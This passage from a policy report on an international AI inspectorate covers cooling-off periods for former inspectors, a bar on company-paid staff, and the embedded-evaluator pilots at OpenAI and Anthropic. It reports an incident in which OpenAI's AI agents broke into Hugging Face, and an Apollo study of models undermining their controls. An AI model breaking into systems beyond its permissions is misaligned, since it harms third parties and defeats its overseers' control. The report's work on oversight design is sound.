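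### Secrecy and cooling-off after departure

The OPCW's lifelong duty of secrecy also bars former staff from using confidential information to private advantage, or publishing anything based on it without written approval. But neither the OPCW's staff rules of 2017 nor the CTBTO's of 2023 list a provision on later employment in their contents. European and American law offers several models:

| Law | Restriction after departure | Period |
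|---|---|---|
| EU Staff Regulations | The institution may forbid or set conditions on a job related to the person's last three years of work, if it could conflict with the institution's interests | Two years |
| US criminal law, federal officials | No representing others before the government on a specific case the official worked on | Permanent |
| US banking law, senior examiners | No pay from a bank the person was responsible for examining during at least two of the last 12 months | One year |

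The ban on representing others would hardly help an AI inspectorate. A former inspector could immediately join a developer and tell it how to hide a training run, as long as she didn't represent it in meetings with the inspectorate. The banking rule is better because it removes the most valuable reward for leniency, a job at the inspected company soon after leaving.

However, the banking rule would let an evaluator study one developer's unreleased model and then move straight to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers already fear outside evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. The EU rule can cover such a move, but the institution decides each case, so a recruit cannot know the outcome in advance.

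The inspectorate could restrict each person's later employment according to what they had seen. A data-centre inspector who counted chips would have to wait a year before joining any company she had inspected, but could join any other company at once. A model evaluator or workload analyst who had seen code, training data or logs would have to wait before joining any AI developer.

The second restriction would cost the engineer in the earlier example about $333,000, because she would spend a year waiting on her inspectorate salary of $127,400 instead of taking home about $460,000 at her company, including shares. Her total sacrifice would rise from $1.3 million to more than $1.6 million. The same wait would cost the chip-security engineer, who would take home $200,000 a year in industry, about $73,000. Paying people to wait therefore removes much of the deterrent for hardware specialists but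 only a small part of it for the best-paid AI researchers.

The cost to the inspectorate is modest. About eight evaluators and workload analysts leave each year. If six of them wanted to join AI developers, paying each for a full year would cost about $760,000 in total, and paying them for six months would cost about $380,000.

A paid cooling-off period of six months seems the better choice for most evaluators, because the inspectorate will probably find it harder to hire them than to pay them, and knowledge of an unreleased model loses much of its value once the model is public. Someone who knows the detection limits of the sensors should wait a year, which would give the inspectorate time to retest and change them. The period should start on the expert's last day of access to the relevant data, so that she can spend part of it doing other work at the inspectorate.

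The waiting period would be difficult to enforce after an inspector left. An international organisation has little power over former staff beyond withholding money it still owes them. The treaty should therefore require member states to stop companies from hiring former inspectors during the waiting period.

### Staff paid by companies

A company could avoid most of these restrictions by lending the engineer to the inspectorate, paying her full salary and promising her old job back. The pay gap would disappear, but she would depend on a company under inspection for both her current income and her next job. A government that lends an expert may also have an interest in the findings, but a company's profits could depend on them. US law generally forbids anyone but the government from adding to a federal official's salary for official work.

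The inspectorate should accept no company-paid staff for inspections, analysis or sensor design. Company engineers could still explain their own equipment during a visit, or test a new method on synthetic data. Accepting free computing time would also make the inspectorate dependent on companies, so it should pay for what it uses. If governments wanted industry to bear the cost, they could charge every developer a fee and put the money into the general budget, so that no company would pay for a particular inspector.

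### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies as "embedded evaluators". According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. The promise followed several incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

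AI companies' arrangements for paying outside evaluators differ widely. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which the non-profit takes no money, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic directly pays its first evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which also cites an open letter from evaluators opposing such commercial ties. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

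A ban on fees would miss some conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz, who thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, writes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. An inspectorate that hired outside firms would have to ask about takeover talks as well as current clients.

The access so far is narrower than an employee's, as Transluce says of its own project. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess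 AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the team, the team must inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Early pilots are bound to be limited, but by 4 December researchers at Nightingale were warning that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

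The evaluators have more freedom to report than to investigate. Transluce controls the text of its report and will disclose what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. However, OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models, which outsiders know least about. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete version. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

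OpenAI also approves the individual evaluators from Transluce and can screen them for conflicts of interest. An inspectorate should let companies submit evidence of a conflict but leave the decision to its own ethics officer, because a company with a veto could reject the evaluator most likely to find problems.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows that unpaid evaluators can still depend on a company. METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for the work, which it did with another non-profit, Redwood Research. The two groups stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they told Reuters that when they drafted, edited and redacted the report, they were influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. Inspectors with a treaty right of entry would have much less reason to worry about this, because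 they would not need another invitation.

Developers have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, Reuters reports. A small inspectorate could not apply this rule to long assignments. If its 12 evaluators had to cover six developers, each developer would get two evaluators, and an illness or a recusal could leave one person to judge a whole company. It would do better to let evaluators work on several companies while keeping each company's files separate.

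Employees who talk to evaluators may take risks too. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this. An inspectorate would face the same suspicion whenever it interviewed a job candidate who still worked for a developer. It should keep applications secret, avoid asking candidates about their employer's confidential work, and send anyone who volunteers evidence of a violation to a separate whistleblower office that has no role in hiring.
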